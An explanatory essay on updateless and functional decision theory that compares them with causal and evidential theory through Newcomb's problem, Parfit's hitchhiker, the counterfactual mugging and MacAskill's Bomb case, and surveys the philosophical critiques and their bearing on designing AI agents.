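# Is updateless decision theory rational, and should advanced AI agents be built updateless?

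## What is updateless decision theory, and how does it differ from its rivals?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what its choice will lead to. In most versions, the agent should choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The versions differ in which probabilities they use. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent compares policies, which are rules that assign an act to every observation it might make. It calculates each policy's expected value using its prior, the probabilities it held before the observation. It then performs the act that the best policy assigns to what it has observed, even when another act has a higher expected value on its current evidence.

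Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory in 2009 on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, later defended a closely related theory, functional decision theory (FDT). Both grew out of dissatisfaction with the two theories that dominate the academic debate, causal and evidential decision theory, which give different answers to a puzzle about two boxes.

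### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017), an agent faces a transparent box A, which holds $1,000, and an opaque box B, which holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor that was right in 99% of past cases has already put the $1,000,000 in box B if it predicted that the agent would take only that box. Otherwise, it has left box B empty.

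Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells the agent to choose the act that has the highest expected value on the supposition that the agent performs it. Supposing that it takes only box B, the agent should be 99% confident that the million is there:

- Box B alone: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So an EDT agent takes one box. Causal decision theory (CDT) tells it to choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value, and nothing the agent does now can alter what is in box B. Let p be the probability that the box is full. That probability is the same whichever act the agent considers:

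- Box B alone: p × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking only box B for every value of p, so a CDT agent takes both. The predictor can follow this reasoning too, so CDT agents usually find box B empty and get only $1,000.

### Parfit's hitchhiker and the transparent boxes

The problems that motivate UDT are ones in which EDT agents do as badly as CDT agents, so EDT is less attractive than the evidence above might suggest. Yudkowsky and Soares take one such problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers a lift into town if the agent will go to a cash machine on arrival and hand over $1,000. The driver cannot enforce the bargain but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Being left to die would cost the agent the equivalent of $1,000,000.

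Once the agent reaches town, it is safe whether or not it pays. Paying has no good effects, so a CDT agent keeps the money. An EDT agent keeps it too, because given that it has already arrived, paying would only be evidence that it is $1,000 poorer. Both agents are *updateful*, meaning that they evaluate their options by the probabilities they hold after learning their evidence, which here is that the rescue has happened. In the desert, an agent that can foresee its own refusal cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver sees this and leaves.

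Suppose the driver is equally likely to misjudge an agent who would pay and one who would refuse. An agent whose policy is to pay then has a 99% chance of losing $1,000 and a 1% chance of losing $1,000,000, an expected loss of $10,990. An agent whose policy is to refuse has an expected loss of $990,000, because it is saved only when the driver makes a mistake. The policy of paying therefore has a much lower expected loss, although the act of paying gains the agent nothing at the moment of payment.

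A variant of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes has the same structure. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B if it forecasts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, will leave the $1,000 in box A. Yudkowsky and Soares call this "precisely equivalent" to the hitchhiker. A full box B corresponds to the rescue, and the $1,000 left in box A to the fare. CDT and EDT agents who see the million take both boxes, because they can see both sums and $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. The predictor forecasts this, so they rarely see the million. The policy of taking both is worth $11,000 in expectation, while the policy of leaving box A when B is full and taking it when B is empty is worth $990,010.

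Many people would nonetheless pay the driver and take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute this to framing, since death in the desert is vivid and breaking a promise to someone who saved your life feels like a moral matter. Philosophers dispute the verdict itself. Wolfgang Schwarz objects that the agent can see the million, and FDT treats that fact as irrelevant. Both sides can agree that an updateful agent, if told of the game in advance, would bind itself to leaving box A. An EDT agent would even pay for a blindfold, because not seeing into box B would return it to the ordinary Newcomb problem, where EDT agents get rich.

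If the predictor simply forecast whether the agent would take one box, an agent could make every forecast false by resolving to take one box only when the million was missing. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, therefore treat an accurate forecast as depending on the agent's whole decision rule. What the agent would do *on seeing a full box* is one entry in that rule, so forecasting it creates no contradiction.

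### The counterfactual mugging

The hitchhiker gets its life in return for the fare, but an agent that pays in Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) gets nothing. A perfectly honest predictor named Omega tosses a fair coin. On tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. On heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. The coin has come up tails, and the agent must decide whether to pay.

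Before the toss, the policy of paying is worth

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. After tails, paying is worth −$100. Nesov closes off the ways round this. The agent will never meet Omega again, so it has no reputation to build. The coin is deterministic, so one cannot console oneself that another self in a parallel world is collecting the $10,000. And the agent hears of the game only after the toss, so it had no opportunity to sign a contract binding itself to pay. An updateful agent that accepts all this keeps its $100. A UDT agent pays.

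CDT and EDT agents are thus dynamically inconsistent, meaning that they would sometimes commit in advance to a different choice from the one they make when the time comes. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, the forum's reference page, shows that they differ in when they stop being willing to commit to paying. If Omega scans the agent in order to simulate it, a CDT agent that could commit itself before the scan would agree to pay, because its commitment would affect what the simulation does. After the scan it would decline, even if it did not yet know how the coin had landed. An EDT agent would agree at any point until it learned the result, because it treats its own choice as evidence of what the simulation does. However, both theories can lead an agent to pay if it thinks that it might itself be the simulation.

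### Dai's algorithm

Nesov posed the problem in March 2009. That August, Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) tried to bring together the forum's ideas while Eliezer Yudkowsky's own theory was still unpublished. Yudkowsky's theory, the forerunner of FDT, appeared the next year in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010). Dai asks what decision algorithm an AI should have and builds the answer in stages.

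The agent is an algorithm with source code S. It receives an input X, a string that contains all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. The world is a program that calls S as it runs, as a chess tournament program might call a chess engine. Since the agent does not know which program its world is, it has a list of candidates, P1, P2, P3 and so on, and a utility function over the ways those programs might run.

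For each possible output Y, the algorithm estimates how the programs would run if S returned Y on input X. Any program that calls S with that input would directly get Y back. The choice of Y also has logical consequences, since a program might contain different code that always gives the same answer as S, and that code would return Y too. The algorithm often cannot work out these logical consequences with certainty, so Dai gives it a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that assigns probabilities to them. The algorithm then returns the Y with the highest expected utility. How the subroutine should work is the unsolved problem of logical uncertainty. Dai later came to doubt the theory.

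The algorithm never deletes the worlds that its input rules out or rescales the probabilities of the rest, as a Bayesian agent does on learning something. The counterfactual mugging shows the effect. Dai writes it as a short program in which the agent starts with $100. (Dai's version swaps the two sides of the coin; the labels here are Nesov's.) On tails, the program calls S with the input "tails" and subtracts $100 if the answer is to give. On heads, it runs Omega's forecast of what S returns on "tails" and adds $10,000 if the forecast is to give. With a perfect forecast, the output "give" leads to $0 on tails and $10,100 on heads, an average of $5,050. The output "keep" leads to $100 either way. The difference of $4,950 matches Nesov's calculation. Omega's forecast need not be close to perfect, because at these stakes the agent should pay as long as paying raises the chance of a favourable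 forecast by more than one percentage point.

An updateless agent still responds to evidence, as Dai's second example shows. An urn holds five red and five white balls, and the agent must state the probability that each ball will be red as someone draws it, with a score that rewards accuracy. The best answer is 0.5 before the first draw, 4/9 after one red ball, and 3/8 after two, which are the same values Bayes's rule gives. The answer given after "red, red" makes a difference only in worlds where the first two balls are red. The other worlds contribute the same amount whatever the agent answers, so they don't affect which answer is best. In the counterfactual mugging, the heads world does affect which choice is best, because it contains a forecast of what the agent does on tails. UDT and ordinary updating can recommend different actions only when something in a world the agent now knows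 it is not in depends on what it does in this one.

### The repair of 2010

Dai's first version chose an output for the one input the algorithm had received. In February 2010 Dai found a case where this fails. Omega copies an agent and tells one copy that it is number 1 and the other that it is number 2. Each must choose A or B without communicating. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose alike.

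Copy 1 asks what its choosing A would imply about copy 2. If it implies that copy 2 also chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses B, and both options are worth nothing. If it implies that copy 2 chooses the opposite, both options are worth $10. Either way, the agent is indifferent and may as well take A. Copy 2 reasons the same way and also takes A, so neither is paid. The copies have different numbers, so the agent could win by assigning a different option to each, but it never considers the two choices together.

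The remedy, UDT 1.1, is to choose the whole input-output mapping at once. In the notation of McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, let f be a mapping from inputs to outputs, E a way in which all the world programs might run, U(E) its utility, and M(f, E) the probability that mathematical intuition gives to E if the algorithm implements f. Then

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E), summed over every E.

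The algorithm finds the mapping f* that maximises EU(f) before it looks at its input, X, and then returns f*(X). In Dai's case there are four mappings, and the two that assign the copies different options tie for the highest expected utility. Both copies break the tie by the same fixed rule, so they choose the same mapping, say "1 takes A, 2 takes B", and each takes the option assigned to it.

The flaw also appears without ties. The LessWrong page describes an agent that sees a coin toss and may ask for $10 or $20, but gets nothing if its request differs from what it would have asked for had the coin landed the other way. Under the first version, an agent with a prior belief that it would ask for $10 after the other result also asks for $10, whereas under UDT 1.1 it always gets $20.

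### Functional decision theory

In FDT, as Yudkowsky and Soares describe it, the agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results, wherever the function is computed. The theory relies on the idea of *subjunctive dependence*. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both subjunctively depends on that function. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither affects the other. If both also happen to be pink, their colours are merely correlated, so imagining one repainted gives no reason to imagine the other repainted.

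A predictor with a good model of the agent is like the second calculator. When an FDT agent in Newcomb's problem imagines taking both boxes, it imagines the forecast changing too, so it compares $990,000 with $11,000, as an EDT agent does. The two theories disagree in the smoking lesion problem, where smoking does no harm but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and, usually, a fatal cancer. An EDT agent abstains because taking up smoking would be bad news about its health, while an FDT agent smokes because the lesion does not compute anything about its decision.

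The formulas for the three theories differ in what the agent supposes. Let V be the value of the outcome, x the observation and a the act. The "do" operator, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sets a variable directly and lets the change affect only what depends on that variable.

- EDT maximises E(V | ACT = a, OBS = x).
- CDT maximises E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x).
- FDT maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)), where P is the agent's probabilities and G a graph of what depends on what.

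The observation x appears in a different place in the third line. An FDT agent uses x to identify which output of its function it is setting, not to rule out possibilities. So an FDT agent that sees a full transparent box and considers taking both boxes will mostly picture itself in front of an empty box.

FDT requires an agent to imagine its decision function returning different outputs. But a function's output is a mathematical fact, so imagining a different one means imagining something impossible, like 6288 + 1048 having a different sum. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of such reasoning the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. The chief difference between FDT and UDT also concerns this reasoning. According to the LessWrong page, Dai does not endorse FDT's graphs and hopes instead for a method of EDT-style conditioning on statements such as "S returns Y".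 The published FDT formula also selects a single act, as Dai's first version did, although Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a form that selects policies.

### Two separate questions

| | Newcomb's problem | Parfit's hitchhiker, once in town | Transparent boxes, B full | Counterfactual mugging, after tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | takes both | refuses | takes both | refuses |
| EDT | takes B only | refuses | takes both | refuses |
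| UDT | takes B only | pays | takes B only | pays |
| FDT | takes B only | pays | takes B only | pays |

UDT and FDT each combine answers to two questions that MacDermott and colleagues separate: whether the agent updates on what it observes, and whether it reasons evidentially, causally or functionally. Their diagrams represent each decision with two nodes, one for the act and one for the decision rule that produces it. An updateful agent conditions on its observation and evaluates acts, while an updateless agent evaluates decision rules without conditioning on its observation. Combining these two options with the three kinds of reasoning gives six theories.

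The transparent boxes test only the first question. The agent takes only box B under all three updateless theories and both boxes under all three updateful ones. Even an updateless CDT agent leaves the $1,000, because its decision rule existed before the forecast and helped cause it. To test the second question, MacDermott and colleagues use a prisoner's dilemma between two agents with identical source code. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The updateless CDT agent defects, because physically changing its own decision rule would not change its twin's. Evidential and functional agents cooperate, whether they update or not. FDT in its usual form is the updateless functional theory. UDT is harder to classify, because Dai meant it to be evidential, while MacDermott and colleagues prefer to group its notion of dependence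 with FDT's.

Giving up updating can also fix a fault that people usually blame on evidential reasoning. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe an AI investor that sees a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who knows whether the scandal is real, and can predict the investor perfectly, sends it a letter asking for $100 million. The researcher sends the letter only if there is no scandal and the investor will pay, or there is a scandal and it will not. After receiving the letter, an EDT agent pays, because paying would mean that there is no scandal and so a loss of $100 million instead of $150 million. Under the prior probabilities, a policy of paying has an expected loss of $100.2 million, compared with $0.6 million for refusing. An agent that reasons evidentially about policies, without updating on the letter,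 therefore refuses to pay.

Updatelessness is also easy to confuse with sticking to a plan. *The entangled dimensions of decision theory*, a 2026 LessWrong post, distinguishes the updateless agent from the philosopher Edward McClennen's "resolute" agent, which updates its beliefs in the ordinary way but carries out a plan it chose earlier. The two can behave alike in the hitchhiker case, because the resolute agent can form its plan in the desert. In the counterfactual mugging, the agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed, so a resolute agent has no earlier plan to keep. An updateless agent still pays, because it follows the plan it would have chosen before the toss.

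## Is it rational to pay when paying can no longer help you?

The case for paying starts from the fact that agents who are willing to pay do better. Agents who would pay the driver get out of the desert, and agents who would leave the $1,000 in the transparent box usually find a million dollars beside it. Yudkowsky and Soares ask which theory you would want a beloved daughter to follow. They think it would be odd to hide decision theory textbooks from her for fear that she would adopt the "correct" theory and do worse in life.

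A second argument for paying is that, before the rescue, the agent would have wanted to commit to it. Even a CDT agent stranded in the desert would bind itself to pay if it could, and would pay a lawyer to draw up the contract. An agent that can pay when the time comes without a contract gets the same rescue and saves the lawyer's fee.

Some academic philosophers reason similarly. *Newcomb's Problem*, a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of an essay collection, describes Preston Greene's "success-first" approach, which judges decision theories by how effectively they bring about what matters. Applied to dispositions, this approach favours leaving the $1,000 even when both boxes are transparent.

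Opponents judge a choice by what it can still bring about, and once the agent is in town, paying achieves nothing. They accept that agents who pay are more likely to survive. Wolfgang Schwarz, who rejects Yudkowsky and Soares's theory in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), says it is standard lore among decision theorists that being irrational is sometimes better for you.

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes assessing acts, dispositions and rules separately, each by its own expected utility. The best disposition for a hitchhiker is to pay, but the best act once in town is to keep the money. These verdicts are consistent because one is about a disposition and the other about an act, so a hitchhiker who pays can have the best disposition and still act irrationally.

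Abram Demski, then a researcher at MIRI, answered in the comments that the best procedure should follow the best policy, and the best policy should prescribe the best acts. MacAskill can reject this requirement without contradicting himself, and much of the disagreement is about whether to accept it.

### The Bomb case

MacAskill's best-known objection is a case called Bomb. The last person in the universe must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and anyone who takes Left will burn slowly to death. Right is empty and costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated the person and put the bomb in Left only if the simulation took Right. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and it wrote a note saying it had predicted Right.

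CDT and EDT agents pay the $100 and live. An FDT agent takes Left because it compares the two policies as they stood before the prediction. A policy of taking Right on seeing the bomb costs $100 almost every time. A policy of taking Left costs nothing unless the predictor errs, in which case the agent dies. At those odds, taking Left has the lower expected cost unless the agent values its life at more than 10²⁶ dollars.

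MacAskill thinks paying when it can no longer help you violates a minimal requirement on any decision theory, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. It requires an agent that is certain what each option will yield to take the one that yields the most.

Demski replies that the person who burns is like a gambler who took a bet with a one in a trillion trillion chance of losing, and lost. Knowing the outcome does not make it a bad bet. On this view, a decision problem includes the process that puts agents into it, and as Bomb is described, an agent who would take Left will almost certainly never see a bomb.

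Taking Left is optimal in the sense that it has the highest expected value under the prior. MacAskill objects that, by the same standard, someone who once expected to prefer avocado should order an avocado sandwich even after learning that they prefer hummus. Demski correctly replies that the policy with the highest prior value is to order whichever filling you turn out to like. But the comparison with gambling is weaker than it looks, because a gambler who has lost cannot get the stake back, whereas the person looking at the bomb can still avoid it by paying $100. Someone who already judges acts by the prior will think this difference is irrelevant, but the comparison gives nobody else a reason to think so.

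Wei Dai's response concedes more to the objection. Dai first asks what the simulation saw. If it saw no bomb, then what the agent does on seeing one had no influence on the forecast, and a UDT agent takes Right like everyone else. The objection therefore applies only if the simulation saw a bomb, in which case the agent cannot tell whether it is the simulation. A selfish agent should then take Right, because its choice doesn't matter to it if it is a simulation about to end, and Left will kill it if it is real.

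UDT cannot represent this kind of selfishness, because its utility function ranks whole histories of the world and doesn't mark anyone in them as "me". Dai regards this as a problem for applying UDT to humans, who plausibly have such values, but not for an AI that lacks them. Another commenter pointed out that even the selfish person would have wanted to commit to Left before looking. Dai replied that the person could say they had made no such commitment, and Dai was not sure how to answer that.

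### Which agents do better?

Schwarz's own example has lower stakes. You have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for one payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, and you will never be in such a situation again. An FDT agent refuses to pay, because people who would refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz calls this recommendation insane, but admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

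Schwarz then questions whether FDT agents really do better. If a CDT agent and an FDT agent both face the blackmailer, the CDT agent loses $1 and the FDT agent is ruined. The FDT agent may still do better over a lifetime because it meets fewer blackmailers. Schwarz accepts that an engineer designing an agent would care about lifetime results, but those results depend on the environment, and in a world where someone punished FDT agents, the engineer would build a different kind of agent.

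Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such worlds by claiming an advantage for FDT only in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends solely on how the agent behaves, or would behave, in that dilemma. A causal theorist can answer that Newcomb's problem is itself unfair, since the payoff depends on the contents of a box, which the agent cannot affect. Schwarz sees no independent definition of fairness on which FDT always wins.

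In his case Procreation, you are deciding whether to have a child, and you know having one would make your life miserable. You have reason to believe your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, you might well not exist, and you would rather exist miserably than not at all. So an FDT agent has the child and is miserable, while a CDT agent does not and is better off, even though nobody in the case punishes FDT agents.

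One commenter objected that the story is inconsistent because every father would need a father who had reasoned the same way, and so on forever. Schwarz replied that the case requires only a significant probability that you would not have existed, which involves no contradiction. A defender of FDT can still say that having children is the best policy if one counts the chance of never being born, and this is correct under a prior that leaves your existence uncertain. But a CDT agent with an FDT father exists and also avoids the misery of having children, so FDT agents do not always end up better off than CDT agents in the same position.

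Schwarz also suggests making agents resist blackmail by changing what they want. A CDT agent with enough pride would rather see both itself and the blackmailer ruined than pay. One that cared about its twin's prison sentence as much as its own would cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks such situations practically never arise.

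### What counts as the same function?

An FDT agent has to know which other processes compute its decision function, and MacAskill argues that there is no fact of the matter about which ones do. His example is a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary calculator would not. If the foreigners use the sign as we do, their calculator computes the negative of each sum, but if they use it to mark positive numbers, the calculator computes the same sums as ours in a different notation. The machine is physically identical in both cases. MacAskill concludes that whether a predictor ran "your" algorithm is also a matter of interpretation, and that FDT therefore gives no definite advice.

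The calculators are not much of a problem, because changing the notation doesn't remove the dependence between them. Anyone who works out what one will show can work out what the other will show, however the foreigners read the sign.

Predictors that are not copies of the agent are harder cases. MacAskill imagines one who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English two. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, accept that an FDT agent takes both boxes in cases like this, such as when a predictor looks only at eye colour. But they also describe Death consulting an appointment book that reliably lists where you will be, and they treat its entries as depending on your decision function. Many possible predictors fall between these two examples, and Levinstein and Soares concede that there is not yet a full theory of similarity between functions that would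 classify them.

MacAskill adds that FDT's advice must change abruptly somewhere along that range. Demski replies, fairly, that any theory that maximises expected value will change its advice abruptly when one option overtakes another. The lack of a theory of similarity is the more serious problem.

Schwarz also objects that FDT has a known problem with impossible suppositions. Anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If an agent falsely supposes that FDT recommends taking two boxes, it follows that the second box is empty, but also that it contains a million dollars and a round square. The agent could refuse to draw such conclusions, but then its probabilities would break the standard rules, because it would remain certain of arithmetic while supposing something that arithmetic refutes. Demski agrees that the problem is serious but thinks CDT has it too, since physics is mathematics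 and a different act would mean a different mathematical fact. Schwarz can reply that the usual versions of CDT require an agent to suppose only that it does something it could have done.

But this objection is to functional reasoning, not to refusing to update. Demski points out that UDT is well defined in a one-player game with known chances, which requires no impossible suppositions.

The paper by Levinstein and Soares appeared in the *Journal of Philosophy*, one of the discipline's leading journals. They argue mainly from cases where they expect readers to agree. In one, Death has predicted where you will be tomorrow and will go there to meet you. You can stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo, and surviving in either city is worth $1,000. You can also climb Mount Olympus, where dying has a net value of $500 because you get to talk to the gods, and surviving has a net value of −$1. Wherever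 Death has decided to go, both cities have a higher payoff than Olympus:

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| You go to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| You stay in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| You climb Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

A CDT agent therefore chooses a city, meets Death there and gets nothing. An FDT agent climbs and gets $500.

An EDT agent climbs too. To show that FDT is better than EDT, Levinstein and Soares use a letter about termites, much like the one about the investor's scandal, and an EDT agent again pays. The paper discusses neither Parfit's hitchhiker nor the counterfactual mugging, so its publication lends little support to paying in those cases. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) cites the paper as part of a welcome trend towards causal diagrams, but criticizes decision theorists' tendency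 to treat such diagrams as heuristic devices whose formal status is unclear.

### The exchange of 2026

The dispute resumed on 29 June 2026 with *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, an essay posted on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. The essay repeats the complaint about impossible suppositions and objects to the obvious repair, which is to ask what you should expect on *learning* that your algorithm outputs a certain act. It argues that this repair turns FDT into updateless EDT and that the smoking lesion problem then returns, because learning that your algorithm outputs "smoke" is evidence that you have the lesion.

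The essay also contains a case that Demski's comparison with gambling does not cover. Everyone falls into a deep sleep, and a predictor with 99.9% accuracy wakes you only if it forecasts that, thirty years after waking, you will painfully cut off your own leg for no benefit. An FDT agent wakes, lives for thirty years and then almost certainly loses a leg, whereas in Bomb it almost never has to carry out its terrible policy. The case has the same structure as the hitchhiker's, with a greater loss, so anyone who would pay the driver because of the policy's value should also be willing to cut off the leg, provided that waking is worth losing a leg.

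Critics in the comments replied that causal theorists still have to explain what an intervention is, or which possible world is the closest one in which you act differently. This shows that CDT has gaps too, but it does not fill the gap in FDT. Other critics objected that the author settled the argument by definition, by insisting that decision theory is about which acts are wise and not about which dispositions are useful or how to program an AI.

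A post of 8 July suggested that people on LessWrong had been working all along on what it called "commitment theory", not decision theory. Since everyone agrees that binding yourself in advance is sometimes worthwhile, the post proposed committing now, once and for all, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Someone who has done this pays the driver and takes Left in Bomb, as an FDT agent would, but they do it to keep their commitment and can admit that the act is irrational.

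The proposal removes much of the dispute over the word "rational", and it makes taking Left easier to understand. It helps less with the case of someone who has made no such commitment and is already facing the mugger. The coin has already landed, so committing now can't win them the $10,000. Anyone who says this person should pay still has to claim that they should act on a commitment they never made, which MacAskill and Schwarz reject.

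### Rejecting both causal reasoning and the mugger

Much of the argument for FDT consists of cases where CDT does badly, but an evidential theorist can accept this and still update. The philosopher Arif Ahmed is a leading defender of this position. The philosophical dialogue *newcomb university* quotes him as writing that one-boxing will enrich us as surely as fire will burn.

Ahmed has also devised newer cases against CDT. In *Frustration and Delay*, a brain scan has predicted which of two boxes you will take, and $1,000,000 is in the other one. You can take a box now, or accept a free $1,000 and choose a box in five minutes. A CDT agent treats the contents as fixed, so at least one box seems to have a 50% or better chance of holding the million, and taking that box now looks worth at least $500,000. The agent expects that if it waits, its later self will pick the empty box. It therefore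 turns down the $1,000, takes a box now and finds it empty.

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, show how a seller could profit from this kind of reasoning. The seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take, and her predictions are 75% accurate. Any box the buyer takes has a 25% chance of containing the money:

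0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

An EDT agent buys nothing. A CDT agent reasons that at least one box must contain $3, because the seller can have predicted at most one purchase. The probabilities that the two boxes are full therefore add up to at least 1, and one of them must be at least 0.5. Buying that box seems to be worth at least

0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50

so the agent buys it and loses 25 cents on average.

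Oesterheld and Conitzer then turn the expected loss into a certain one. The boxes go on sale on Tuesday, after the seller has made her prediction. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. The CDT agent foresees that it will buy a box on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average, so it pays. It could have kept all its money by refusing both offers. Even if the seller's accuracy were below 75%, she could still profit by adjusting the prize, as long as she predicted better than chance. A buyer could escape by secretly tossing a coin, but a program whose source code the seller has read may have no way to be unpredictable.

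In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz answers that this works only against a CDT agent that relies on the probabilities it held before deliberating. In the version of CDT he prefers, an option must still look best at the moment of choice. Once the agent settles on a box, it expects that box to be empty, so it cannot rationally settle on either and stays undecided. If the seller cannot foresee how the indecision will end, the agent makes a profit on average. If she can, Schwarz finds no stable choice, so this version of CDT gives no answer, though he thinks buying nothing is intuitively better than buying a box.

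He is more troubled by a case from the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, in which the agent picks one of three boxes and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next. The predictor has already predicted which box the agent will end up with. She has left that box empty, put $100 in the one after it, and attached a $100 loss to the remaining box. A CDT agent will pay to swap whichever box it picks first, and it ends up $60 poorer if the predictor is right. An EDT agent keeps its first box and breaks even.

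In 2017, Oesterheld also applied evidential reasoning to distant agents, an idea now known as evidential cooperation in large worlds. If the universe is big enough, it probably contains many distant agents who reason much as we do but have different values. We can't trade with them or even contact them. But if I give some weight to their values, that is evidence that they give some weight to mine. Suppose I give up one unit of what I value to help them, and their help would bring me three. Helping is then worthwhile if it raises the probability that they help by more than one third. The argument depends on how strongly our choices are correlated, which is hard to estimate for agents nobody has met. CDT agents ignore this correlation because nothing they do affects anyone so far away.

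None of this requires an agent to stop updating. An EDT agent cooperates with distant agents because it does not know what they have chosen, just as it takes one box because it does not know what is inside. In the counterfactual mugging, it already knows that the coin came up tails, so it refuses to pay. One can therefore think that CDT is wrong about Newcomb's problem, buy nothing from Oesterheld and Conitzer's seller, and still refuse to pay the mugger. The drawback is that one also refuses to pay the driver, and does pay when the letter about termites arrives.

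### What philosophers choose

In surveys of philosophers, more respondents favoured taking two boxes than one in Newcomb's problem. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, 31% of 931 respondents favoured two boxes, 21% favoured one and 47% gave some other answer. In 2020, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 39% of 1,071 respondents favoured two and 31% favoured one. The 2020 figures leave out 714 people who skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough.

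The two surveys also covered different groups of philosophers, and respondents in 2020 could endorse more than one answer. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, an analysis posted on LessWrong, therefore looks separately at the departments most comparable with those of 2009. In those departments, 43% favoured two boxes and 28% favoured one. The gap was much wider among 48 decision theorists in the full 2020 sample, of whom 73% favoured two boxes and 21% favoured one.

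Not all the one-boxers in these figures support updatelessness. The survey asked about the ordinary problem, in which EDT and UDT agents both take one box. Some one-boxers would presumably take both boxes if they could see the million. A survey would have to ask about the transparent boxes or the mugger to find out how many philosophers favour updateless choice.

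## Can an updateless agent cope with limited knowledge and with other agents?

The thought experiments so far specified the prior. The coin was fair, so each side had a probability of one half. A real agent needs a source for its prior, and it cannot work out everything that follows from what it knows. Nesov brought this limit on reasoning into the counterfactual mugging by replacing the coin with a digit of pi.

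### The mugging with a digit of pi

In Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), Omega announces that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8 and asks for $100 because the digit is even. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have paid $10,000, but only to an agent that would have paid $100 for an even digit. An agent that has not calculated the digit gives odd and even a probability of one half each, so the policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950, as it did with the coin.

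A problem arises when the agent can do the calculation. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, a LessWrong post, imagines that you write a decision algorithm while unsure of the millionth digit, for an agent that will later be able to compute it. You would probably want the algorithm to pay even when it has a proof that it lost. But the agent can't simply avoid the calculation. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* points out that it should still calculate the digit if someone offers it an ordinary bet. The agent therefore needs *logical updatelessness*, which means using its knowledge for the bet but, when the mugger asks it to pay, acting as if it had never done the calculation.

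A coin could have landed the other way, but the 10,000th digit of pi could not have been odd. Nesov proposes that Omega can still test what the agent would do if the digit were odd by replacing the part of the agent's program that checks the digit with the opposite result, then running the edited program to see whether it pays. A commenter asked how Omega would do this if the question were whether 0 is even, and concluded that there is no objective answer to what an agent would do if a false piece of arithmetic were true, so the result depends on how Omega makes the edit.

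Omega could avoid editing the agent's arithmetic by telling a simulated agent that the digit is even and watching what it does. But an agent that can calculate the digit would notice the falsehood, realise it was in a simulation, and agree to pay. When the digit really was even, it would refuse, so it would collect the $10,000 for odd digits and lose nothing for even ones. *Doubts about Updatelessness* describes this strategy and argues that an Omega that tampers with the agent's arithmetic poses an unfair problem. Suppose two agents both know the digit, but one calculates it in a roundabout way that Omega's edit misses. Omega will judge them differently because of how they think, regardless of what they would actually do.

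The same post shows that an updateless agent can gain by learning something before it chooses a policy. In its example, a mugger pays $2 if a hidden bit is 1 and asks for $1 if it is 0. The agent may first look at a second bit, which matches the hidden one 75% of the time.

- Pay regardless: 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50
- Look, and pay only if the second bit is 1: 0.5 × (0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1) = $0.625

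Looking helps as long as the mugger, in working out what the agent would have done, leaves the second bit as it was.

### Too ignorant or too late

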